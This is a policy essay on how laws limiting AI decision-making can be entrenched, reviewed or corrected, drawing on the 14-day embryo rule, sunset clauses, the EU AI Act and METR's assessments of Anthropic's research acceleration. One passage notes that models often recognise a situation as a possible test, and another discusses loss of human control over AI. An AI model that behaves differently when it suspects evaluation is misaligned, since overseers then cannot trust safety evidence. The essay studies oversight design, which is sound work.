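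A third view is that the rule gave way once automation had spread, as Collingridge's control horn would predict. Britain fits this best. The people who wanted to abolish Article 22 complained about its cost to organisations using or buying AI, and they largely got their way. But leaving the EU gave Britain its first chance in decades to rewrite the rule by itself, and a government keen on deregulation might have taken that chance even if few companies had automated anything. France's change coincided with the GDPR, which expressly let countries authorise automated decisions by law. And in the EU as a whole, the rule became stricter in 2023, when automation was far more common than in 1995.

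The three views imply different outcomes for a lender with offices in Belfast and Dublin. Until February 2026 both offices worked under almost the same rule, and now only the Dublin office does. If the rule had been limiting automation, Belfast should start making far more decisions without staff, while Dublin carries on as before. If the rule was too narrow to matter, little will change in Belfast, because the lender had already automated what it wanted under the contract exception. Showing that the rule was relaxed because of automation would also require older records showing that lenders came to depend on the software before they pressed for the change, and that governments relaxed the rule most where that dependence was greatest.

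Researchers would also need to know what reviewers do, such as how long they spend on each file and how often they overrule the software. A regulator could also insert deliberately wrong recommendations into a sample of files, without affecting real applicants, and count how many the reviewers catch. The Commission collected little such evidence before proposing its change. Turki (2026), in *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover*, reports that the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus without a full impact assessment.

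The United States never adopted the rule. In *The Right to a Human in the Loop* (2017), the legal scholar Meg Leta Jones attributes the difference to how lawmakers viewed computers. European lawmakers saw automated judgement as a threat to a person's dignity and gave people a right to human involvement. American lawmakers were more inclined to see computers as fairer and more objective than the people they replaced, and encouraged automation. American credit law, for example, accepts statistically sound scoring systems but requires lenders to give reasons when they refuse someone.

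If Jones is right, the timing of the European rule doesn't fully explain its survival. Americans had computers at least as early and could have passed the same limit, but they were worried about different things. Europe's rule may have lasted because voters and judges there still shared the belief behind it, and a country that copied the rule without sharing that belief might not keep it for long.

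The comparison also weakens the claim that Europe's rule protected people from the worst outcomes. Michigan had no such rule and let software accuse people of fraud on its own, but the Dutch tax office still ruined families even though it was under the European rule and had officials review the cases. However, an American defendant has less protection than a French one. In 2016 Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a computer's estimate of whether an offender would commit another crime, as long as it didn't determine the sentence. France applied a similar "sole basis" rule to offices and companies in 1978, but it barred judges from using such a profile as a basis at all.

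Better evidence may come from recruitment. Privacy Track's *Automated Recruitment* reports that European data protection authorities have chosen automated hiring decisions for their joint enforcement work in 2027. They could ask every employer they inspect how many candidates the software recommended rejecting, and how many of those a recruiter then decided to interview.

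## Should an early limit be made hard to change?

Britain took nearly five years to loosen its rule on automated decisions, even though the change needed only an ordinary Act of Parliament. Some supporters of limits on AI want to entrench them in law, which would make them harder to change than an ordinary statute. The United States Constitution is entrenched in this way. An amendment usually needs the approval of two-thirds of both houses of Congress and then three-quarters of the states, and Americans have adopted only 27 since 1789.

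Suppose that the country with the welfare office writes into its constitution that only a human official may stop someone's benefit.

### A government that expects temptation

In the *Odyssey*, Ulysses has his sailors tie him to the mast so that he can hear the Sirens without steering towards them. Jon Elster, a Norwegian social theorist, used the story in *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979) to explain why a rational person might give up some of their options. Ulysses knows the song will change what he wants, and he trusts his present judgement more than his later one.

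The welfare ministry can foresee quite precisely how it will be tempted to loosen the limit. One winter, claims will jump, money will be short, and the supplier will offer to let the software stop benefits without a caseworker. The minister will probably think that this winter is an exception. If the rule requiring a caseworker is in the constitution, she won't be able to change it before the winter ends.

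Elster later doubted that the story fits societies. In *Ulysses Unbound* (2000) he pointed out that Ulysses ties up himself, whereas people who write constitutions mostly tie up others, such as their opponents and citizens not yet born. He cited the Norwegian historian Jens Arup Seip, who thought that people in politics never try to bind themselves. A society also has nothing like the mast, because if enough powerful people want to ignore the constitution, only other members of the same society can stop them. And people often write constitutions during a crisis, so they may be less calm than the successors they are trying to protect from rash decisions.

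These doubts weaken the analogy more than the rule. Claimants may have good reason to want protection from ministers, even if no minister ever agreed to be bound. But the rule's supporters then have to justify it to the people it binds, rather than simply say that those people are binding themselves.

### Rules made before anyone knows who will gain

People who make a rule early may also be fairer, because they know less about how it will affect them. The philosopher John Rawls called this kind of uncertainty a "veil of ignorance" when he imagined people choosing principles of justice without knowing what place they would have in society. In *Veil of Ignorance Rules in Constitutional Law* (2001), the American law professor Adrian Vermeule looked for real rules that make officials uncertain how a decision will affect them. The 27th Amendment, for example, delays any change in the pay of members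 of Congress until after the next election, so those who vote for a rise can't be sure of receiving it.

Entrenchment can have the same effect, because people can't predict how a rule that lasts fifty years will affect them. A deputy voting on it doesn't know whether her grandchildren will own shares in an AI company or live on benefits. The French deputies of 1977 knew even less about who would later profit from selling credit scores. By contrast, when British MPs reconsidered the European rule in 2021, many businesses could already say what it cost them.

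For AI, though, this ignorance is already disappearing. The companies that sell the software know how a limit would affect them, and so do the officials whose jobs it would protect. Ignorance also has a drawback, as Vermeule recognised, because people with nothing at stake have less reason to learn about a decision. Lawmakers who can't tell who will gain from a rule usually can't tell whether it will work either, so they can write a bad rule even if they are impartial.

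### Reassuring a rival

An insurer might keep its human claims handlers if it were sure that its competitors would keep theirs. The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that people can gain in bargaining by giving up their freedom to act. A government's rivals have little reason to hold back if it can drop a limit in an afternoon, but they would at least have some warning if dropping it took years of public votes.

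But rivals also need to know that the government is obeying the limit. A foreign government can read the constitution, but it can't easily see whether a caseworker read the file before clicking "approve", or whether an officer thought about a target before confirming it. An entrenched limit also binds only the country that adopts it, and that country can't easily drop the limit if its rivals don't follow. Entrenchment therefore reassures rivals best when the same rule binds all of them and somebody can inspect them. A national law can provide both for insurers, but armies would need a treaty.

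### Jefferson's nineteen years

Thomas Jefferson argued against binding later generations in a letter to James Madison, dated Paris, 6 September 1789. He thought that the earth belongs to the living and that the dead have no rights over it. Using mortality tables, he calculated that half of the adults alive at any moment would be dead in eighteen years and eight months, which he rounded up to nineteen years. He concluded that every constitution and every law should lapse after that time, and that anyone who enforced it for longer was using force without right. By this reasoning, a limit on AI adopted in 2026 would end in 2045.

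Jefferson expected the objection that the living can always repeal a law they dislike. He replied that the power of repeal isn't enough, because factions take over assemblies, bribery corrupts them, and private interests lead members astray. A law may therefore stay in force for years after a majority wants it repealed.

Madison answered in February 1790 that the dead leave improvements as well as rules, and that a generation that enjoys the improvements may owe something in return, such as repaying the debts that paid for them. He warned that a government that had to start again every nineteen years would lose the respect that comes with age, and that there might be a gap with no government. Property would lose value as the laws protecting it neared their end. He also thought that people consent to a law by leaving it in place. Without this tacit consent, he argued, even majority rule would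 bind only those who had expressly agreed to it.

Tacit consent is a good answer where a simple majority can repeal the law, but a much weaker one where the law is entrenched. If 60 per cent of voters want AI to handle benefit renewals and the constitution requires two-thirds to change the rule, the rule stays, but its survival doesn't show that people agree with it. Madison is more convincing about expiry. If the ban on automated benefit decisions had a known end date, a supplier could wait for it, and the ministry might stop training caseworkers a few years before.

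### Early mistakes, locked-in values and lost benefits

An entrenched rule also preserves its authors' mistakes. The French law of 1978 might have missed a scheme like robodebt, and a constitutional version would have been harder to amend. The usual reply is to entrench a broad principle and let judges apply it to new machines, as the EU's Court of Justice did with SCHUFA's credit scores. This makes mistakes in the wording less serious, but judges then decide what the limit covers, and voters who disagree can't easily change it.

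Some philosophers worry about preserving the values themselves. In *AGI and Lock-In* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that very advanced AI could allow an institution to pursue a fixed set of values for millions of years. Human officials die and their successors reinterpret the rules, but people could copy an AI system exactly and check the copies against the original. William MacAskill describes the same danger in *What We Owe the Future* (2022). If a society that accepted slavery had fixed its values permanently, slavery might never have ended, and MacAskill thinks people today probably have serious moral blind spots too. A permanent ban on AI judges could be the result of one.

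MacAskill also accepts that people may need some lasting rules to keep the future open. A limit on AI authority could be one, because people who still make the decisions can reconsider the limit later, but may not be able to regain control once they have lost it. This is a good reply as long as the limit can be changed. A ban that nobody could ever amend would prevent a permanent loss of control, but the ban could itself turn out to be a permanent mistake.

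Adam Thierer, an American policy analyst, argues in *Permissionless Innovation* (2014) that people should generally be free to try new technologies, and that policies designed to avoid the worst outcomes also prevent the best ones. If the software would wrongly stop fewer benefits than officials do, an entrenched rule lets the officials' extra mistakes continue, and a later amendment does nothing for the claimants already harmed. Supporters of the limit can reply that without it the office would lose the caseworkers it would need if the software got worse. That is a strong reason to keep some caseworkers, but a weaker reason to have them do every review forever.

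### What lawmakers know at the start

Elster's original argument still applies when lawmakers know little about AI, because they can predict that governments will be tempted to save money in a bad year, as they always have been. But it is an argument against sudden changes made under pressure. It gives no reason to obstruct a correction that follows several years of evidence and debate.

Vermeule's argument holds only while people don't know who will gain, which for most uses of AI won't be long. Reassuring rivals gets harder, because inspectors don't yet have a reliable way to tell whether a person made a decision. Jefferson's objection gets stronger, because a generation that has used AI judges for thirty years will know far more about them than the one that banned them, and it's hard to see why the earlier generation should overrule the later one. Thierer's argument changes less, since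 early lawmakers know as little about the benefits as about the harms.

A legislature acting early should entrench very little. The best candidates are limits based on who has the right to decide, because they need the least forecasting.

### The 14-day rule

Britain's limit on growing human embryos in the laboratory is an example of a firm early limit. In 1982, four years after the first birth from in vitro fertilisation (IVF), the government set up a committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock. *The 14-day rule for embryo research* (Nuffield Council on Bioethics, 2025) explains that the members thought embryos deserved some legal protection, but not enough to forbid all research. They considered when an embryo might begin to feel pain and when it becomes a single individual. Biologists link individuality to the primitive streak, a groove that appears at about two weeks. In 1984 the committee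 recommended a limit of 14 days, as an American advisory board had done in 1979, and Parliament adopted it in 1990.

Warnock later explained why the committee chose a number. If the law had named only a stage of development, a researcher accused of keeping an embryo too long could have claimed that it was developing unusually slowly, and a court would have needed experts to decide. "But everyone can count up to 14," she wrote. She admitted that the number was partly arbitrary and could have been slightly different. The Act also requires research to stop if the primitive streak appears before day 14, but nobody can go past day 14 by arguing that the streak has not yet appeared.

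The rule barely restricted researchers at first. According to the Nuffield Council, laboratories of the time could keep embryos alive for only five or six days. Warnock wrote that nobody got past nine days before 2016, and Scientific American notes that the rule did not prevent any projects until then. Progress Educational Trust's *The Warnock Report and the 14-day rule* reports that the committee had not expected this to last so long. The rule's survival for its first 26 years is therefore weak evidence of its strength, because it prohibited only what researchers couldn't yet do.

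In 2016, teams in Cambridge and New York grew embryos for about 13 days, then destroyed them to stay within the 14-day limit. Some scientists then wanted to grow embryos for longer, hoping to learn about miscarriage, heart defects and spina bifida. Otherwise, they could study the weeks after day 14 only through animals, laboratory models and tissue from ended pregnancies.

Warnock still wanted to keep the limit for the time being, for reasons she openly called political. Scientists had persuaded her that they could learn a surprising amount from even two or three more days. But opponents of embryo research had always predicted that the limit would be extended, and she feared that reopening the law could lose everything researchers had gained since 1990. "I am not particularly proud of my timidity," she wrote. This is the argument about reassuring rivals, applied within one country. The limit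 let people who distrusted scientists tolerate the research, but only if it stayed unchanged.

### Who has moved the limit since 2016

The International Society for Stem Cell Research (ISSCR), whose guidelines many scientists follow, was the first to loosen the 14-day limit. Its 2016 guidelines prohibited growing embryos past 14 days, but in 2021 it removed this research from the prohibited list, as The Hastings Center explains. The new guidelines allowed for the possibility of such research under special oversight and called for public discussion (Progress Educational Trust's *New embryo and stem cell research guidelines* quotes the passage). National laws still applied.

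In *ISSCR*, a letter to *Nature*, Johnston, Baylis and Greely (2021) objected that the society had dropped the 14-day limit without proposing another, though the three disagreed with one another about the ethics of embryo research. An article on the Royal Society of Canada's website criticised the ISSCR for acting before the public discussion it was asking for, which might just as well have favoured a shorter limit. It also warned that countries without rules could become havens for the research. According to ASHBi (2021), a research institute at Kyoto University, Sawai and colleagues feared that the public would see the change as a broken promise and that international cooperation would suffer if only some countries kept to 14 days.

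In November 2024, Britain's regulator, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority, made a more cautious proposal. It wanted a new upper limit of 28 days, but researchers would have to convince a licensing committee that each project needed the time beyond day 14. Thompson argued in *HFEA Chief Executive, Peter Thompson, on the special status of the embryo* that researchers still had work to do on the first 14 days but would learn different things from the following weeks, and that it was right to learn as much as possible from each donated embryo.

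Only Parliament can make this change, as the HFEA acknowledges, and the government hasn't asked it to. In July 2025, a health minister said her department had no current plans to extend the limit, according to Parallel Parliament's *Human Embryo Experiments* (2025). In a Lords debate on 4 June 2026, another minister said there was no time to reform the Act in the current session (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Baroness Deech, a former chair of the regulator, called for a select committee and a draft bill, and warned that reform would take years even if it started at once. A Nuffield Council on Bioethics briefing from the same period gave autumn as the date for the final report of the council's own review. In early December, the council's *Public dialogue* still presented the future of the rule as an open question, and the limit is still 14 days.

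Britain never entrenched this rule. It is in an ordinary Act, which Parliament can amend by a simple majority. Parliament added new research purposes in 2001, revised the Act in 2008 and allowed a treatment for inherited mitochondrial disease in 2015, but left the limit unchanged. Since 2016 the limit has survived because ministers are short of time and the subject is controversial. The ISSCR dropped its prohibition five years after laboratories came close to the limit, but the Act's limit is still in place after ten. An ordinary law can therefore be very firm, and a constitutional ban would mainly have made it harder to adopt something like the 28-day proposal.

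The fact that Parliament has kept the 14-day limit on embryo research is poor evidence that people agree with it. In a 2017 YouGov poll of 1,740 people, cited by the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, 48 per cent favoured extending the limit to 28 days, 19 per cent wanted to keep it, and 10 per cent wanted to ban embryo research altogether. But nobody knows how much benefit the limit now prevents. In a companion briefing, the Council found no study that had grown human embryos past 14 days, even in countries that might allow it, so the benefits of a longer limit are still only predictions.

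The rule also leaves out embryo models, which scientists can now grow from stem cells. Some of these resemble parts of an embryo at 18 to 21 days, yet no British law specifically covers them. When Parliament chose a clear number in 1990, it couldn't foresee that researchers would make something so like an embryo without fertilising an egg. The Nuffield Council wants the Act to state that the models are not embryos and to set separate limits for them. Progress Educational Trust's *The Dutch Embryo Act at a crossroads* describes a Dutch bill that would address the same problem by changing the legal definition of an embryo.

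### Counting days and counting decisions

Lawmakers who want to limit AI authority can copy parts of this approach. Warnock's committee included many non-scientists, and the six years between its report and the Act gave the public time to get used to the idea of embryo research. Parliament also created a regulator, required records that inspectors could check, and made breaking the limit a crime punishable by up to ten years in prison.

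Legislatures can't copy the 14-day limit on embryo research when they limit AI authority. A rule that requires "meaningful human involvement" in a decision is like a rule that names a stage of an embryo's development, because someone has to investigate each case and experts may disagree, as two Dutch courts did about Uber's drivers. A legislature could set a simpler limit, such as allowing each caseworker to decide no more than ten benefit cases a day. Inspectors could easily check that, and would quickly catch an office where caseworkers each approve forty. But the 14-day limit works because an embryo can't do three weeks of growing in two. A daily cap on cases wouldn't ensure meaningful involvement, because a caseworker can approve ten files in a minute and spend the rest of the day on something else.

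Embryo research is also much easier to monitor. Researchers need a licence, and patients donated only 675 embryos in 2019. The imaginary welfare office does 132,000 reviews a year, so it makes 675 decisions in little more than a working day.

The other big difference is timing. Laboratories couldn't reach the embryo limit for decades, but AI can already do much of the work that people want to reserve for humans, so offices and suppliers would know from the first day what a limit was costing them. The closest equivalent to the embryo limit is a ban on AI making a decision that it could perhaps make but no institution has yet handed over, such as sentencing an offender. Nobody's budget depends on AI doing it, so a ban costs little at first. France's ban on using automated profiles in court has lasted since 1978 under similar conditions.

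An ordinary law on AI might not last as well as the Act of 1990. No industry depends on embryos older than 14 days, so the embryo limit has never faced a well-funded campaign to remove it. Many limits on AI authority would face one as soon as they began to cost suppliers money.

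## How can a limit be built so that its mistakes are found and corrected?

Britain's 14-day limit on embryo research may be in the wrong place, but Parliament still hasn't decided whether it is, ten years after laboratories came close to it. Collingridge wanted people to make decisions whose mistakes they could find and undo much faster than that. He called such decisions corrigible. AI-safety researchers use the same word for an AI system that accepts correction, but Collingridge used it to describe decisions, and a decision to set a limit can be corrigible.

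### What makes a mistake cheap

Collingridge put his advice in several ways that he considered equivalent. In Croy's account, people deciding in ignorance should make decisions that are easy to correct, choose systems that are easy to control, and keep their options open. A decision is easy to correct if people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, then end the damage at little expense. A system is easy to control if whoever runs it can respond to trouble quickly and loses little in the meantime. Keeping options open means having workable alternatives ready, which is easier with many small units than with a few large ones.

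Genus and Stirling also draw on the idea of insensitivity to error, from the same 1980 book. A choice is insensitive to error if making the wrong one, noticing and correcting it is little worse than choosing correctly in the first place. They also explain Collingridge's distinction between control and correction. An office that reverses a wrong letter on appeal has corrected an error, but society controls the software only if it can change what the software is for or stop using it.

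Finding and correcting mistakes costs money. Somebody has to monitor the decision, which for Collingridge meant continuously checking its real consequences for errors. The error itself does damage, which lasts longer if people are slow to respond. The remedy also costs money, which he called the control cost. Where nobody can estimate the control cost, he preferred options with low fixed costs, so that people have less invested if they turn out to be wrong.

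### Checking the software and checking the limit

Suppose the welfare office has handed its 132,000 yearly reviews to the software, which wrongly cuts off one claimant in every 2,000, or 66 a year. An experienced caseworker could look for these errors by deciding some of the files again without seeing the software's answer. If the files were picked at random, the office would have to recheck about 6,000 for a 95 per cent chance of finding even one error. That would take nearly three caseworkers working full-time for a year.

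But the errors that matter most are all among the claimants whose benefits the software stopped. Suppose it stops benefits for 2 per cent of claimants, or 2,640 people, and one in forty of those decisions is a mistake. The office then needs to recheck only about 120 files for the same chance of finding an error, which takes one caseworker twelve days. Monitoring can take little staff time if the office knows what kind of mistake it is looking for.

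The remedy costs more because, although the office can switch the software off in a minute, somebody then has to do the reviews. If the office has kept five caseworkers who can judge a file unaided, it can go back to reviewing everyone once a year. Most of the cost of being able to undo the delegation is therefore those five salaries, which the office has to pay even in years when the software works well and the money looks wasted.

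A limit on the software needs the same treatment, but the mistakes it causes are harder to see. A claimant whom the software wrongly cuts off gets a letter and can complain. If an official wrongly cuts off a claimant when the software would have decided correctly, neither the official nor the claimant has any reason to blame the limit. The ministry has to look for such cases, for example by running the software on the same files, storing its answers and having an independent panel examine the disagreements.

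The ministry can also write the limit so that a mistake does less harm. If the rule reserves every review for officials and turns out to be unnecessary, thousands of people will have waited weeks for nothing. If it reserves only decisions to stop or reduce a benefit, the software can renew the rest the same day, and an unnecessary limit delays far fewer people. The software may then renew benefits that it should have stopped, but a wrong payment usually harms the ministry less than a missed payment harms a claimant.

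How hard the limit is to change depends mostly on who can change it. British ministers can adjust part of the UK's rule on automated decisions by regulation. This lets them correct a mistake faster than Parliament could, but it also lets them weaken the rule when they are under temporary pressure.

### Can anyone work out how much to spend?

Croy doubts that keeping decisions flexible removes the need for forecasts. A ministry can't spend its whole budget looking for errors, so it has to decide how much to spend on flexibility. To do that, it needs to know roughly how often things will go wrong and how badly, which Collingridge said nobody can forecast early on. In 1908, for example, nobody could have estimated the cost of monitoring air pollution from cars. The money might also be wasted if mistakes turn out to be rare or trivial. Croy thinks people may reasonably choose a less flexible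 course when a problem is urgent, as in the search for a cure for AIDS.

Croy also objects to the advice to "keep your options open", because every decision closes some options and opens others, and the number left is always practically infinite. People want to keep the useful options, but they can't identify those without some idea of the future.

Collingridge argued that people can judge how flexible a system is from the system itself, without predicting what it will encounter. Croy replies that people build systems for their benefits, not for flexibility, so they need to know whether the flexibility is worth what they give up for it.

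Collingridge's answer works better for AI authority than Croy allows, because the ministry can count its caseworkers and already knows what harm a wrongly stopped benefit does. But Croy is right about harms nobody has thought of. A ministry that rechecks 120 files won't notice that claimants with good advisers have learned which phrases get better results from the software, unless someone already suspects it.

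Croy's proposal is more modest than Collingridge's. Where knowledge is scarce, people should pursue several options and make sure some of them are easy to correct. The ministry could let most offices use the software and have a few keep deciding for themselves. It wouldn't need a precise forecast, and it would get a comparison group, which the Polish colonoscopy study lacked.

This mostly succeeds, but it has two weaknesses. Four human-run offices couldn't take over the work of fifty others, though their staff could train replacements. Croy also assumes that software which only supports a human decision is easier to correct than software which decides. That is true at first, but the welfare office began with this kind of software, and by the third year its caseworkers were clicking "approve". An option stays easy to correct only if someone keeps checking that people still use it as intended.

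Making a limit easy to correct also achieves nothing if the people who can see a mistake have no power to fix it. Australia's robodebt scheme ran for years after critics had exposed the harm. Genus and Stirling explain that Collingridge thought learning by trial and error required groups with different interests to share power, each with a veto. But they find that he never explained how to decide who is affected, or how poorer and weaker groups would gain influence over the decision.

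Vetoes for everyone would also protect whatever rule was in force, because the supplier could block a tighter limit and the claimants' group could block a looser one. A smaller power might work better. The law could give a claimants' organisation the results of every recheck, and the right to force a public hearing if the error rate passed a set level. Parliament would still make the decision, but it would have to address the issue when the organisation forced a hearing.

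### What happens if nobody acts?

Parliaments are busy, so much depends on what happens to a rule when they neglect it. Gersen (2007) points out in *Temporary Legislation* that temporary and permanent laws formally differ only in this default. A temporary law lapses unless legislators renew it, while a permanent one stays in force until they repeal it. The default matters a lot because passing anything is hard.

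| Device | If nobody acts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Expiry clause: the limit lapses on a set date unless renewed | AI may decide | Opponents of the limit can simply wait |
| Review clause: someone must re-examine the limit at set times | The limit stays | The review may change nothing |
| Evidence trigger: the limit changes when a measurement passes a set level | The limit stays until someone reports the measurement | Whoever measures has the power |
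| Burden of proof: AI may decide only after its supporters show that it is safe | People go on deciding | A useful system may never get approval |

Most countries already apply the burden-of-proof rule to medicines, which a company can't sell until it has shown a regulator that they work and are acceptably safe. For AI, it is difficult to decide what counts as proof, because trials reveal little about later dependence and models often identify a situation as a possible test. The rule also suits objections about how well an AI performs better than objections about who has the right to decide.

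Parliament could put the expiry date on the permission rather than on the limit, so that the software's authority to stop benefits ends after three years unless a new vote renews it. If nobody acts, the decisions return to people. The supplier has to make its case again, with three years of results for everyone to examine. Gersen notes that repeated dealings also give lobbyists a reason not to mislead legislators, because they can expect to be punished for it next time.

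Anthropic's safety policy includes an evidence trigger that shows how such triggers behave, although it concerns how far AI is speeding up AI research, not which decisions people must make. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that the company reaches the threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and the automation of research is a plausible cause.

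In early November 2026, Anthropic told investors it might soon meet this threshold. Cotra, who works at the AI evaluation organisation METR, argued on 6 November that the company had already crossed it. Four days later, Anthropic said it had met the threshold, citing what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress.

A related dispute concerned an earlier warning threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that its mid-July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed this threshold. METR had unusually good access to the company's data, though Anthropic had the right to redact what METR published. An outsider without that access would have had little chance of showing that the warning should have been triggered. If the welfare ministry ties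 its limit to the software's error rate, someone other than the supplier or the managers should count the errors.

### Do legislators really reconsider temporary laws?

The idea behind expiry clauses dates back at least to Alexander Hamilton, whom Gersen quotes defending the clause in the United States Constitution that limits army funding to two years at a time. Hamilton expected it to make Congress debate the need for an army regularly and in public, so that the opposition could raise the alarm. Gersen argues that temporary laws suit new risks especially well, because legislators know more by the second vote and a public that overreacted to a recent shock has had time to calm down. But he also warns that legislators may pass a law with less care if they think it is only temporary, and that a careless second vote wastes whatever they have learned.

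Expiry dates have a mixed record in the United States. In 1976 a state passed the first general "sunset" law, which makes agencies close unless the legislature renews them, and half the states soon had one. Gersen reports that the reviews took a lot of work for uncertain benefits, and cites the judge and legal scholar Guido Calabresi, who thought the reviews had removed only trivial rules that would have gone anyway. Congress renewed most of the temporary parts of the Patriot Act, the anti-terrorism law of 2001, after an intense debate. It let a ten-year ban on certain assault weapons lapse in 2004, despite proposals to make it permanent. Expiry dates therefore sometimes end laws, but the lapse of the weapons ban doesn't show that Congress had studied it and found it useless, because its opponents only had to prevent a vote.

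Later writers disagree about whether the second look is worth much. Kysar (2011), in *Lasting legislation*, argues that expiry dates give lawmakers neither better information nor more flexibility, and that they damage the political process. Lauenroth (2025), in *Sunset Provisions in National Security Legislation*, defends them as a way to reconsider the balance between security and liberty, and thinks critics who blame temporary laws for excessive powers have mistaken correlation for causation. The R Street Institute, an American think tank, likewise argues that an approaching expiry date forces Congress to do oversight it would otherwise neglect. The best example for this view is from 2015, when Section 215 of the Patriot Act, which the government had used to collect Americans' phone records in bulk, expired on 1 June and Congress ended the bulk collection the next day. But Congress had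 renewed the section several times while the public knew nothing about the programme, which Edward Snowden revealed in 2013.

Experience with expiry dates in Britain and Australia is discouraging. The University of Birmingham's *Sunset Clauses* reports that few members of Parliament attended most debates on renewing Britain's counter-terrorism powers. Parliament twice renewed the power to detain foreign terrorism suspects without trial, and gave it up in 2005 only after the country's highest court had ruled against it. Australia's intelligence service had special powers to question and detain people, which had an expiry date and were examined by an official reviewer. AUSPUBLAW's *The Dangers of Sunsets in National Security* (2016) predicted that politics would decide whether these powers continued, whatever the reviewer found. Australia's Parliament extended them several times before it abolished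 the detention power in 2020.

The largest study of sunset laws covers American states from 1963 to 2022. It compares changes in states with and without these laws, and separates laws that apply to whole agencies from those that apply to particular rules, according to the Cicero Institute's *Do Sunset Laws Actually Work?*. The Archbridge Institute's *The economic effects of sunset laws* reports that the agency laws brought the most consistent gains, though these varied a lot between states. Sunset laws worked best where the threat of expiry was credible and legislators actively chose to renew. Elsewhere the expiry dates became symbolic. One of the researchers works for the Cicero Institute, which wants leaner government, and limits on AI have purposes besides efficiency.

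An expiry date on an AI's authority is a credible threat only while people can still do the work without it. If the welfare office has no caseworkers left in the third year, nobody would process benefits if the software's authority lapsed. Everyone knows that parliament won't allow that, so the renewal vote is a formality.

Expiry dates may still help an early limit to pass. *An Experimental Test of Sunset Clauses* (Underhill and Ayres, 2022) suggests that these clauses affect whether opposing parties can reach the compromise a law needs. It cites earlier research finding that bills with sunset clauses were more likely to pass. Governments once used a time limit to reach agreement on restricting a weapon that hardly existed.

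### Five years without bombs from balloons

At the Hague Peace Conference of 1899, delegates discussed a permanent ban on dropping explosives from balloons. William Crozier, an American army officer, persuaded them to limit the ban to five years. He argued that nobody could steer the balloons of the time, so their bombs would fall on soldiers and civilians alike. But he thought a later aircraft might strike accurately at a decisive moment, shorten a battle and save lives, and he didn't want to ban such a weapon before anyone knew what it could do.

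This was a sensible answer to the dilemma's information problem. The delegates banned what they could judge and promised to revisit the ban. But the five years ran out before the next conference met in 1907, so for a time there was no ban. The lapse made no difference because air forces didn't exist yet.

By 1907 steerable airships were flying and the Wright brothers had flown an aeroplane. The conference renewed the ban until the end of a third conference. Britain and the United States signed, but France, Germany, Russia and Italy did not join. In 1911 an Italian pilot dropped small bombs by hand on Ottoman positions in Libya. The ban stopped applying once a country outside it joined a war, so it was not in force in 1914 when German airships and aeroplanes bombed Liège and Paris. The war also prevented the third conference, so the ban has never formally expired, although air forces ignore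 it.

Because of the time limit, the ban came up for renewal just as the weapon was becoming useful, when the countries that expected to use it had the most reason to refuse. An AI limit with an expiry date could likewise come up for renewal in the year when suppliers have the most to gain from letting it lapse. But a permanent ban might have done no better. The same 1899 conference banned shells designed to spread poison gas, with no end date, and both sides in the First World War were firing them by 1916. Crozier was also right that the technology would change, but for several decades it changed for the worse. Bombers had killed hundreds of thousands of civilians by 1945, before the accurate weapons he had imagined were developed.

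### The EU's AI Act

The EU relied on reviews when it passed the AI Act in 2024. The Act bans a few uses of AI and puts duties such as record-keeping and human oversight on "high-risk" ones. The high-risk list includes software that decides who gets public benefits, so it would cover the welfare office.

Article 7 lets the European Commission change this list without a new law. It can add a use within an area the Act already names, such as education or employment, if the risk is at least as great as that of the uses already listed. It can also remove a use that no longer poses a significant risk, as long as people's overall protection doesn't fall. Either Parliament or the national governments can block a change. The Commission's power lasts five years and renews automatically unless one of them objects.

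Article 112 requires the Commission to consider every year whether the high-risk list and the bans need changing. By August 2028 it must report on whether the list needs new areas, and by August 2029 it must review the entire Act. Both are then due every four years. The EU has to pass an ordinary law to correct a mistake in the bans or add an area to the list. The Act's duties stay in force even if a review is late.

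This design is reasonable by Collingridge's standards, since the part most likely to be wrong is the easiest to change. But the first big correction came outside the review process. The duties for most of the high-risk list were due to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the Commission proposed delaying them because the technical standards that companies needed weren't ready. Under its proposal, the duties would start some months after it confirmed that the standards were available, with a final deadline in case they never were. Parliament and the governments preferred certainty and chose fixed dates. The 2026 changes moved the start to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices.

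The EU thus changed its limits before they took effect. It had learned that companies and standards bodies weren't ready, which is a good reason for delay, because a duty doesn't protect anyone if nobody knows how to meet it. But it hadn't learned whether the duties prevent harm or block useful systems. Under the 2024 timetable, the report on the limits is due in August 2028. By then there will be eight months of experience with most of the list and none with AI in products.

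Meanwhile, offices keep buying software. The 2024 Act already gave public authorities until August 2030 to make existing systems comply. A welfare office that installed its software in 2025 could therefore use it for five years before the oversight duties applied, long enough to become dependent on it.

### Can a review arrive in time?

American states usually review sunset laws every four to twelve years, according to the Mercatus Center, a research centre in Virginia. AI changes faster than most of what those laws cover. In November 2026, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. If that continued, the EU's four-year review interval would see as much progress as eight years at the earlier pace, and a twelve-year interval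 would see as much as twenty-four.

The estimate is uncertain. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. At 1.4, four years would contain between five and six years of earlier progress. Most of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers, unlike judging whether a claimant is telling the truth. But even the lowest figure is no reason to lengthen the intervals.

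Governments also can't simply replace a schedule with a test score. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), also at METR, report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are getting harder to measure as they improve. A trigger based on measuring the best models' capabilities may become unreliable just as it starts to matter.

A review of the welfare office can lag behind the best models, though, as long as it comes before the office depends on its software. That dependence develops only as fast as people change their habits and leave their jobs. In the imaginary office, a review after twelve months could have caught the caseworkers' habits changing, but by four years the software was already sending the letters. Better models may bring dependence sooner, since staff come to trust accurate advice more quickly and a supplier can make the system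 much more capable through an update, without a new contract for the ministry to examine.

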